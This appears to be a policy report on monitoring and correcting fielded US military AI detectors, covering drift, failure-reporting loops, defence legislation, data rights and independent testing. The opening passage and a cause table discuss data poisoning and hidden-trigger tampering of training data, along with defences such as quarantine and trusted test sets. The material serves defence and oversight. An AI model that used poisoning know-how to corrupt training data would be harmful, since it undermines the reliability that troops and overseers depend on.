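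If only a few datasets are corrupt, the defender can do better by checking consecutive updates. A large change in the weights could come from either a poisoned dataset or a clean one that is correcting earlier damage. Hu and Duan's check combines the last two updates to cancel out the influence of older ones, so that the defender can reject a suspicious dataset. They prove that the model then converges even if the individual attacks are very large.

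These proofs concern general degradation, not backdoors, and the negative result doesn't mean every persistent attack will succeed. But the guarantee for rare attacks may not help much in a war, where an enemy could stage something for almost every flight.

Quarantine also delays the response. In the earlier example of an enemy that changes its disguise every 30 days, adding a week of quarantine to a seven-day response would cut average recall from 68% to 57%. Given how much poisoned data it took to affect the TNO detectors, a unit facing rapidly changing camouflage could easily lose more to a long quarantine than to poisoning.

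The balance is different for a model that serves a whole fleet, because one bad update would reach everyone. A reasonable compromise is to train a temporary model for one unit and one task on fresh data, have a person check its detections, and train the fleet's model only on data that have passed every check.

### Section 1512

Congress has told the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI but has left most of these choices open. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorization act, became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the Secretary of Defense until 16 June 2026 to develop and implement a department-wide policy. The policy must cover security throughout a system's life, staff training, and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect AI systems against corruption and unauthorised manipulation.

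The section's list of specific threats includes model tampering and supply chain attacks but not data poisoning. The list isn't exhaustive, so the policy can still cover poisoning. The requirement to monitor for corruption gives the department good reason to include it. The section doesn't set a quarantine period or require a trusted test set.

Section 1512 also required a review of the department's AI security practices, with a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. It doesn't require the department to publish the policy or the report, and it is unclear whether the department met either deadline. Section 1513 calls for a security framework that covers suppliers, tampering and incident reporting. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, expects the section's procurement requirements to establish baseline protections against poisoned training data.

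## Failure reporting and corrective action

Once monitoring shows that a fielded model has got worse, someone has to find the cause, correct it and check that the correction works. The US military has long had a method for doing this with equipment, called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). It is a closed loop, which means that a report stays open until the people responsible have dealt with the failure. The standard guide is the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-2155* (1995), which covers hardware and its associated software. The department confirmed in a 2019 notice that the handbook was still current.

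### The classic loop

A radio that goes dead in a vehicle would pass through seven steps:

1. Report: the crew records which radio failed and what happened.
2. Verify: a technician confirms the fault.
3. Analyse: engineers find the part that failed and examine it.
4. Assign a cause, such as a solder joint that cracks in the cold.
5. Correct: the manufacturer changes the joint.
6. Confirm: modified radios pass a cold test and keep working in service.
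7. Close the report.

According to *Failure Reporting*, a guide from the engineers' professional body IEEE, the first report should identify the failed item, describe the conditions, the symptoms and what the item was doing at the time, and give a preliminary view of how it failed. For step 2, the Department of Defense handbook calls for built-in tests (checks that the equipment runs on itself) where applicable.

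A failure review board oversees the process. According to a tutorial from the training company Vskills, the board should include the project's reliability engineer, the designer and others who can help, such as a test engineer. The tutorial warns boards against arguing over blame and against classifying failures as random, with no action needed.

### Why learned models don't fit

A learned model can violate all four conditions under which failure reporting and corrective action works best: the failure is a distinct event, a technician can reproduce it, it comes from an identifiable part, and replacing that part doesn't change anything else.

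A single wrong output may not be a failure. A detector with 80% precision that makes 1,000 detections a week will raise 200 false alarms even if it performs as it did in testing, and that is too many for a board to investigate individually. The tutorial's warning about "random" failures therefore needs adjusting, since many of a model's errors fall within the rate that users accepted. But the unit should keep a record of them, because 40 errors that look random individually may all involve the same bridge.

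Reproducing the error depends on what the unit saved. An engineer with the original frame and the same weights can usually repeat the mistake. Sending the drone back to the scene usually won't work, because the light has changed and the vehicle has gone. A built-in test can confirm that the processor works and the weights are intact, but a model with intact weights can still make errors in snow.

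When a fielded model fails, the cause is often a gap in the training data, and engineers can't find it by opening up the model as they would a radio. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, lists this opacity among the obstacles to diagnosing failures. It also calls for periodic retesting and careful version control. Retraining a detector on snow can make it worse in the desert, whereas a new solder joint is unlikely to make a radio worse in the heat.

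### What should count as a failure

An adapted scheme could open a full investigation for any of three reasons:

| Type of failure | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Recall for lorries in woodland is below 70% | Enough verified cases for a statistical test |
| Cluster | The model mislabels 6 of 20 fuel tankers, when 1 in 20 is normal | The original cases and some new ones |
| Single event | A wrong label contributed to a strike on civilians | One case |

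For a cluster, the team can calculate how often chance alone would produce it. If the model normally gets a share p of cases wrong, the probability of at least k errors in n independent cases is:

P = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. With a normal error rate of 5%, about one in 3,000 groups of 20 tankers would have six or more errors by chance. An analyst who sorts old errors by place, hour and vehicle type might examine that many groups and find one such cluster by luck. The team should therefore check the suspicion on tankers other than those that prompted it.

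The team should act before someone gets hurt. Kapusta and colleagues adapt their terms from a military safety standard, in which a mishap is one or more events that cause harm and a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. By these definitions, a fall in recall is a hazard as soon as it begins. They define risk as a combination of severity and probability, so a rare error that could kill civilians may deserve attention before a common one that wastes analysts' time.

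### Finding the cause

Because engineers can rarely read the cause from the weights, they have to infer it from which cases go wrong:

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Errors follow one camera or aircraft | Repair or recalibrate it |
| Environment | Errors follow terrain, season or weather on every aircraft | Train on images of the new conditions |
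| Target change | One type of target is affected and the rest are not | Collect images of its new appearance and revise the labels if necessary |
| Labelling | Independent reviewers reject the recorded labels | Correct the labels and recalculate the score |
| Software | Errors begin with an update | Repair or reverse the update |
| Operator | Errors follow a crew, zoom setting or threshold | Change the training, settings or display |
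| Attack | Errors follow a hidden trigger, a stolen account or a supplier | Isolate the suspect data and start a security investigation |

Here an attack means tampering with the data, model or software, while a new camouflage net counts as a target change. Causes can combine, and the board also needs a "not yet known" entry so that nobody has to guess to finish a form. Checking the labels early is useful because if they are wrong, the model may not have declined at all, and retraining on them could create the reported problem.

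These comparisons are possible only if the unit preserves the evidence when the report arrives. That means suspending routine deletion and copying the original images, the exact model build, the threshold, the sensor settings and the record of the operator's actions. The unit should also save similar cases that the model got right. Otherwise, if every saved error comes from a dusty road, investigators may blame dust without seeing that many correct detections came from dusty roads too.

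Some of the evidence should go into a held-out test set before engineers start work on a fix. All the data from any one flight should go into either the training set or the test set, so that the new model can't pass by recognising a lorry from its training data.

### Corrections short of retraining

Retraining can take weeks, so users need some protection in the meantime. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a Defense Department checklist for responsible AI (RAI) published by Tradewind AI, calls for procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. There are also milder options.

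**Restricting the conditions of use** is usually the safest option if crews can tell when the restriction applies. They can easily follow "Do not use below 500 metres", but not "Do not use on unusual images". The unit also needs evidence that the model still works in the remaining conditions, and people to search the areas it no longer covers.

**Changing the threshold** takes seconds but trades one kind of error for another. Suppose a detector displays everything scoring above 0.60 and finds 50 of 100 vehicles, with 12 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 might reveal 20 more vehicles but add 48 false alarms. Recall would rise from 50% to 70% while precision fell from 81% to 54%, which may be acceptable for a search team but far too inaccurate for a weapon.

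**Warning users** is also quick, but it relies on busy people remembering the warning. The warning should describe the specific fault and what to do about it, such as "This version misses parked lorries at dawn, so search the road yourself." The West Point study suggests that analysts who are told only that a model is unreliable could reject its good detections.

Reverting to an earlier model makes sense when the problem began with a new version. It is much less likely to help when operating conditions have changed, such as when it snows, because the older model will face the same conditions. Before reverting, engineers should test the older model on the evidence preserved from the failure. They also need its old threshold and any software it depends on, and they should expect the errors that the newer version fixed to return.

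Local commanders should be able to stop using a model without waiting for a board to decide, but resuming use should require evidence. Pausing unnecessarily loses some detections, while resuming without justification exposes everyone to the same failure again.

### One case from report to closure

In a hypothetical case, a unit has 12 drones with thermal cameras, and the drones' detector had a recall of 80% at dawn when it entered service. One morning, soldiers report that the detector failed to mark two lorries they could see on a road.

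The report of two missed lorries proves little, because a detector with 80% recall would miss both 4% of the time if the misses were independent, and soldiers seldom report the lorries it finds. But when the monitoring team saves the video and reruns the model on it, the model misses both lorries again, which rules out a fault in the radio link or the display.

The team then looks for more cases. Friendly vehicles report their own positions, and 60 of them passed under the drones at dawn in the previous two weeks, each on a separate trip. The model found 33, or 55%. If recall were still 80%, a result that low would occur less than 1 time in 10,000, so the board opens a rate failure.

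Colder mornings are the obvious suspect. However, six of the drones had recently received new camera software:

| Drones | Friendly vehicles at dawn | Detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera software | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| New camera software | 30 | 9 | 30% |

Both groups flew in the same cold weather. To rule out a difference in their routes, the unit flies one drone from each group past the same 20 parked vehicles at dawn. The model finds 16 with the old camera software and 6 with the new software. The update changed the contrast of the thermal image, and the board records the cause as software.

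On the fourth day, the unit restricts dawn flights to the six drones with the old camera software. Lowering the threshold would recover only 3 of the 21 missed vehicles in the saved images, and an earlier model finds only 10 of the same 30 vehicles. Restoring the old camera software on every drone would work, but it would also reopen a security hole that the update closed. The unit therefore asks for the model to be retrained.

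Before any training begins, the board sets its conditions for closure. Recall at dawn with the new camera software must reach 75%, and no other result may fall by more than five points. The held-out test has 100 vehicles in each row:

| Held-out flights | Fielded model | First retrained model | Second retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn, new camera software | 31% | 80% | 78% |
| Dawn, old camera software | 80% | 79% | 80% |
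| Midday, new camera software | 82% | 67% | 81% |

The first retrained model fixes the reported problem but now misses a third of the vehicles at midday, because its engineers trained it almost entirely on dawn images. The board rejects it. The engineers add midday images, and the second version passes. Its precision is also within five points of the fielded model's.

The report stays open for another month of service, during which the new model detects 39 of 50 friendly vehicles at dawn, or 78%. The 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 89%, which rules out a return to 30% but not a modest shortfall. The board closes the report and adds a rule that one drone must test any camera update on parked vehicles before the others install it. The decision to close still relies on data from friendly lorries, so the board could be wrong about enemy vehicles if they give off heat differently. A later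 report of the same kind should therefore reopen the case.

### Section 1501 of H.R. 8800

Congress has considered requiring a central programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. The proposal is in section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which its cyber and technology subcommittee drafted in May 2026. The federal government has no comprehensive programme of this kind, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

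The section defines an incident as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in real use or a realistic test;
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The third of these could cover performance drift, but only loosely fits it. The section doesn't define "materially", and a decline spread over four months is hard to call an event. A model whose recall has fallen from 80% to 60% may also still help the mission more than having no model. The department would need to add numerical limits, such as the rate and cluster definitions above, before a unit could know what to report.

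A designated official would sort each report by whether it needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For the two higher levels, the official would coordinate steps such as retesting or restrictions on deployment. Department-wide cases would also require a written corrective action plan, and operational use could continue only after validation that the unit had put the plan's measures in place. This requirement is weaker than closure under FRACAS, because a unit could prove that it had installed new weights without showing that they worked. In the invented case, the first retrained model would have met it.

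The section would help monitoring in two ways. It would give investigators timely access to logs, system data and model information, which outside teams often lack. It would also require annual unclassified reports to Congress from 2027 to 2031, with an optional classified annex, covering how many reports were filed, the trends and the corrective actions. The public record does not currently include even the totals.

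Section 1512 of this bill (not the section 1512 enacted for fiscal 2026) calls for a registry of version history and performance on AI platforms shared across the department. The registry would make it easier to revert to an earlier model, but it would probably not cover a detector built for a single drone programme. Section 1513 calls for procedures to field systems rapidly after material changes to their models, data or operating conditions.

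Section 1501 was not law as of 3 December 2026, because Congress had not passed a final defence act for fiscal 2027. The full committee approved the bill in June, with the reporting programme among its technology provisions (MeriTalk). The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the Iran war (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate leaders then hoped to attach a negotiated defence act to a year-end spending package and said the text might appear within days (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The negotiators could keep the subcommittee's wording, change it or drop the section.

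### Failures that nobody reports

Section 1501 would base the programme on established safety reporting systems, but such systems can badly undercount problems, as happened with medical devices. In 1986 Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, found that under 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration. A 1990 law then required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices.

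Under-reporting would hinder the search for rare failures most. In the earlier example of the misidentified ambulance, collecting five reports from forty drones would take two and a half months if crews reported every error, but just over two years if they reported only one in ten.

Section 1501 would make reports of incidents and vulnerabilities mandatory and protect people who make them in good faith. It would cover troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors, but only against punishment "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley's lawyers think this may give contractors less protection than they hope for. An operator who reports having approved a wrong target might have the same worry, since a superior could punish the operator for the approval rather than the report.

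People also can't report failures they don't notice, and a reporting duty that is too broad could overwhelm the official in charge. One report a year from each of Maven's 100,000 users would come to about 274 a day. Software could group similar cases before a person reads them. It could also attach the image, settings and model version to each report automatically, which would make reporting quicker for the crew.

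The number of reports is a poor measure of how often a model fails. If crews report 2% of 1,000 errors in one month and 6% of 500 in the next, reports rise from 20 to 30 while errors fall by half. Random audits are a better way to estimate the error rate, and reports are more useful for finding kinds of failure that auditors didn't know to look for.

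## Who is responsible for monitoring in the US military

In the US military, different organisations are responsible for acting on failure reports, paying for corrections and deciding when to take a model out of service. The rules cover planning for performance drift in much more detail than responding to it.

### DoD Manual 5000.101

The most detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. It governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which checks whether they work for their users in realistic conditions. The manual extends this testing into the years after fielding.

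The programme manager, who runs the purchase and upkeep of a system, has the broadest duties. The manager must write a plan for sustaining the model and, in doing so, consider whether the programme can build data pipelines to update it as missions change. The plan must also set criteria for triggering new operational tests and performance reports after fielding. The manager might choose a new camera or a ten-point fall in recall as triggers, but the manual doesn't give any numbers.

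Each programme also needs a test strategy with measures such as precision and recall. The strategy must identify which measures testers will have to re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change, and include a plan to monitor for changes that may require more testing.

The services' test organisations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, must "enable timely detection of data drift". They must also support monitoring of fielded systems, for example through automatic alerts and ways to revert to an earlier version. For independent tests, they keep a dataset that the developers never see, similar to the trusted test set that helps protect a model against poisoning.

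"Data drift" usually means a distribution shift in the inputs, which may be harmless. A test organisation could arguably meet that requirement with software that compares the brightness of images, even if nobody measured recall. Another clause directs test organisations to support the evaluation of changes in effectiveness caused by "model drift", so the manual is meant to cover more than changes in the inputs. But it doesn't set a minimum number of verified cases or a schedule for checks.

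The manual still seems to be in force. *DoW Issuances*, the official list named for the Department of War, the department's newer secondary name, listed it without changes in a version with entries from July 2026. However, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including testing requirements. The manual is department policy, so the board could presumably excuse a programme from writing a monitoring plan. It is unclear whether it has done so.

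The manual's largest gap is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers Maven's vision detectors but not Maven's language models. The department promised to extend the manual when test procedures for the newer types of AI matured. Until it does, monitoring duties will be least clearly defined for the models that the Pentagon replaces most often.

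### Who holds the data, money, skill and authority

The table shows how the means of monitoring and repair are typically divided. The details vary by contract.

| Organisation | What it has | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Unit or combatant command | Sensor data, operator corrections and the choice of whether to rely on the model | Engineers, training data and often the weights |
| Programme office in one of the services | The budget and the contract | Evidence from the field and someone able to retrain the model |
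| Vendor | Engineers, training methods and often the weights | Field data, which may be secret, and approval for changes |
| NGA, the geospatial agency | Satellite imagery, labels and the vision models it produces for Maven | Reports of how those models perform in use |
| Service test organisation | Independent testers and withheld test data | Recent ground truth and access to the model |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Independent oversight of selected programmes | Test results from the services |
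| CDAO | Department-wide guidance and control of Maven Smart System | Data and cooperation from the services |

Suppose a brigade moves from desert to forest and its detector starts missing lorries. The crews have the images that show the problem, and they can stop relying on the detector that day. But the contractor has the weights, and its contract pays for one update a year, so the programme office would have to find money for another. The contractor's engineers may not have clearance to see the new images, and the test organisation's withheld images may all show desert, so it couldn't tell whether an update worked. Everyone could do their formal duties and the brigade might still wait months for a better model.

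Skilled staff are hard to assign because the department hasn't fully identified its AI workforce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying that workforce. The department planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. As of September 2025, it had sent GAO no further information.

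The division between services causes more delay. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a study by a US Navy officer, reports that Army AI usually arrives as part of a vehicle or other platform and follows that platform's contract and test plan. Approval to run a model on the Army's main network doesn't carry over to computers in the field. Services also don't have to accept each other's test evidence. If the Air Force certified a model that monitors aircraft engines, the Navy would test it from scratch before using it on ships' turbines. Because the services' records are so separate, one service could easily find a fault in a shared model without prompting the others to check for it.

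### Authority to withdraw a model

The manual calls for the technical means to disengage a model or restore an old version, but doesn't name the person who decides to use them. A commander can usually tell people to stop using a detection display, as special operators in Somalia did with Maven's first algorithms. This is harder if the model is built into a munition. It is also harder if many commands share one model, because withdrawing it everywhere would take it away from units for which it still works.

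*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible protection for troops who depend on the system, but it means a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault will need an official's permission to fix it. The contract should therefore name that official and set a deadline for an answer.

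The memorandum defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to include detecting and recovering from unintentional declines in performance, but its public text never uses the term again, so it doesn't assign this work to anyone. The classified annex it called for may assign it.

Britain places more responsibility on individuals. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, calls for Responsible AI Senior Officers within the ministry's main organisations. A unit with a failing model would then have a named officer to contact, although that officer would still need test data, money and a contractor to repair it.

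### The CDAO and NGA

The manual requires the CDAO to issue guidance and best practices for testing AI, but the office's stated mission is to accelerate the adoption of data and AI. It also runs Maven Smart System, and its chief, Cameron Stanley, previously led Project Maven, according to GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The people who run Maven can get its logs and understand its failures, but they also have an interest in showing that it works, so someone outside the office should check its results.

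The CDAO used to report to the deputy secretary of defence. In 2025 the Pentagon moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and some analysts warned that this could bury AI work within the organisation. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy chief, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office move much faster. The office was renamed in November 2026, but the laws and policies described here still call it the CDAO.

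The Pentagon office assigned in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces vision models and sets standards for geospatial intelligence. In 2024 it announced a pilot program to accredit AI models used in that field. Accreditation could give users a common record of what each model can do and where it was tested. But it describes how a model performed when it was tested, so it would help with drift only if it expired or if certain changes, such as a new region or sensor, triggered another test.

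### Maintenance by soldiers and contractors

Much of the delay in the brigade example arises because the people who see the problem are far from the people who can fix it. Cruickshank and Kohtz, two US Army majors, propose to reduce this delay by dividing maintenance between field and depot. Soldiers would monitor and retrain models in the field, contractors would do depot work such as replacing a model with a new design, and both would work on some major updates.

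Cruickshank and Kohtz argue that soldiers can learn to carry out a retraining procedure, but designing the procedure and its tests often takes an experienced data scientist. The Army may not have enough data scientists to do all the work itself. Leaving all of it to contractors is simpler to plan, but it separates the people who maintain a model from those who use it.

*Planning for AI Sustainment* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2024) estimates the cost of maintaining a hypothetical detector on the vehicles of the Army's nine armoured brigades. Each brigade would go to a major training centre once a year and hold one or two exercises of its own. Over 20 years, maintenance by contractors alone would cost about $30.2 million. Using soldiers for most of the work would save about $11.6 million, or 38%.

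| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Estimated cost, nine brigades over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors do everything | Expertise and simple planning | Distance from users; cost rises with use | $30.2 million |
| Soldiers do field work, contractors do depot work | Quick local response | Needs trained soldiers and suitable data rights | $18.6 million |
| The service does everything | Full control | Shortage of experienced data scientists | Not estimated |
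| A central office maintains one model | Can compare evidence across the fleet | Slow if links are weak; may not suit every region | Not estimated |

Even the contractor option costs only about $170,000 a year per brigade, so cost is a weaker argument for the hybrid plan than speed.

For a visit to the training centre, Cruickshank and Kohtz estimate 40 hours for retraining, 320 for collecting and labelling data, and 320 for monitoring the model and its data. At their contractor rates, this would cost $52,800, so a programme that budgeted only for retraining would cover about 6% of the cost.

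These figures are illustrative, as Cruickshank and Kohtz acknowledge. They are based on one model and a peacetime training schedule. The hourly cost of a soldier includes salary and a small allowance for training, but not pensions, housing or the value of other work the soldier could be doing. The contractor rates are based on typical pay, so a company might charge more.

The hybrid plan may also be too slow for the daily retraining that Cruickshank and Kohtz say some models need. For an ordinary exercise, they allow 120 hours to collect and label data and 32 hours to retrain the model. The two soldiers in their proposed maintenance team, each working 12 hours a day, would need more than six days for one update, even if they did no monitoring. Contractors could help with the labelling, but then the unit would again depend on them. Newer models that handle many tasks without extra training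 could reduce this work, and Cruickshank and Kohtz expect them to change how maintenance is done.

Local retraining also makes it harder to know what the Army is using. If nine brigades each retrain the same detector, the Army will have nine different detectors, and testing one won't show how the others perform. A brigade that trains, tests and approves its own model may also judge it generously. One solution is to let soldiers retrain the model but have the Army's test organisation score it on images the brigade has never seen. The brigade would only need to send the new weights, which would take 52 minutes for the small model in the earlier radio-link example.

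### Data rights

Soldiers can't retrain a model unless the contract gives the government the weights, the training software, the original training data and instructions for testing the result, along with permission to use them.

Government purpose rights in technical data let the government give the data to another company for government work. Limited rights mostly restrict use of the data to the government itself. Cruickshank and Kohtz think limited rights might be enough if soldiers do the retraining, but recommend at least government purpose rights so that the programme can change its maintenance plan later. Without those rights, a service unhappy with its contractor might have to pay for a new model. They also cite a RAND study that found government offices had avoided going to court by giving in to vendors' claims that data were proprietary.

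DoD Manual 5000.101 tells testers to help write contracts that give them access to training data, weights and training methods. But access for testing doesn't necessarily include permission to retrain. A test organisation might be able to show that a model's performance has declined while the soldiers using the model have no right to change it.

Courtney notes that some commercial licences restrict a product to particular programmes or users, so the Army might need a legal review before using a model that the Navy bought. The January 2026 strategy told officials to add "any lawful use" language to future AI contracts, but that doesn't change existing ones.

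These decisions have to be made early. Cruickshank and Kohtz cite a GAO estimate that nearly 85% of a system's operating and support costs are determined by the time the military approves its requirements. If a programme office doesn't think about retraining until the model's performance declines, it will have to negotiate with a vendor that may be the only one able to fix the model.

### Section 1533 and the next defence act

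Congress has ordered the Pentagon to bring some of this work together. Section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 creates a team, led by the CDAO, to write a common framework for assessing AI models. Its members come from the services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and other offices. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, sets these deadlines:

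| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name organisations to lead on AI in particular areas of work |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Disband the team, after naming a successor |

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the first deadline. The law requires a briefing to congressional committees within 30 days of each of the first four steps, but doesn't require the department to publish anything.

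The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and time periods for validating models. The team could set time periods that require regular checks after fielding, but the section doesn't mention drift, and a single assessment by 2028 would satisfy its wording.

Its definition of a major AI system would also leave out some important models. A system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and meet tests of its purpose and importance. Maven Smart System should easily qualify. A mine-detection model used by a few dozen sailors probably wouldn't, even though an undetected mine could sink a ship, unless the department counted the model as part of a larger system.

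The presidential memorandum set a tighter deadline, giving the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, including for the "sustainment" of high-security systems. It called for publication only where appropriate. It is unclear whether the agencies finished on time.

H.R. 8800, the House bill for fiscal 2027, would add to these requirements. The model registry in its section 1512 could help investigators identify which units use a faulty model. The rapid-fielding procedures in section 1513 could shorten the wait for a retrained model, but their value for safety would depend on how much testing they required. Neither section was law as of 3 December 2026, nor was the incident-reporting programme in section 1501.

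### Speed and independent checks

The argument for moving faster is strong when a fielded model is already failing. Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, so a model retrained on summer foliage might not be approved until after the leaves have fallen. Extra checks can therefore keep a model in use after it is known to be worse than its replacement. The January strategy goes further, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

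Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied similar reasoning to DOT&E, the independent Pentagon office that judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions and is responsible for the AI test manual. In a May 2025 order, he wrote that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The order reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. That eliminated nearly 100 civilian posts.

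In a June 2026 report, GAO found that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a purchasing route meant to deliver new equipment quickly, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). These programmes include all kinds of equipment, and the low number isn't necessarily a result of the cuts.

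The services can still detect drift without DOT&E, which doesn't monitor fielded models day by day. The greater risk is that no outsider will notice when a programme has a weak monitoring plan. The programme manager who decides what triggers new tests has a budget and schedule that those tests could upset, and the vendor may want its contract renewed. An independent tester is more likely than either to report results that are inconvenient for them.

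The public can also see less of what independent testers find. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that transparency about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons is one of the office's most important functions. The Pentagon could withhold the test results that need to be secret and still publish whether a programme had a monitoring plan and had followed it.

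Independent testing slows updates less than the dispute suggests, because scoring a model is quick once a test set exists. At one image a second, a computer can run a new model on 1,000 withheld images in about 17 minutes. Most of the delay comes from getting approvals and collecting images of new conditions. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to simplify approvals and pay for test sets in advance, rather than to cut the number of independent testers. When a unit enters a region for which no test images exist, speed and independent testing do conflict, and a commander may reasonably use a promising update on a few platforms while testers gather evidence.

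Courtney proposes matching the review process to the risk. Office software would get an automated review within 72 hours, tools such as intelligence aids would get a 15-day review, and targeting systems would go through the full process. This is a sensible way to save testers' time, but targeting models are the ones an enemy is most likely to make obsolete with a new disguise. They would need a faster route for small updates, with a fixed set of tests and an easy way to restore the old version.

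Removing barriers doesn't guarantee speed. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They argue that it removed old requirements without building enough capacity for evaluation, and they criticise the June memorandum for making assurance a priority without naming a responsible office or directing money to it. The memorandum does require the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to write a risk strategy and test methods, but the criticism is fair for the continuing checks on models in service.

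According to Courtney, the January strategy's monthly reports concentrate on new capabilities. Courtney recommends adding automated drift detection for fielded models to the CDAO's reporting dashboard, holding quarterly joint reviews of the priority projects, and updating the safety evidence for every fielded AI system each year. A dashboard would make it harder for senior officials to overlook a decline, provided it showed how many verified cases each score was based on and which models had no recent score.
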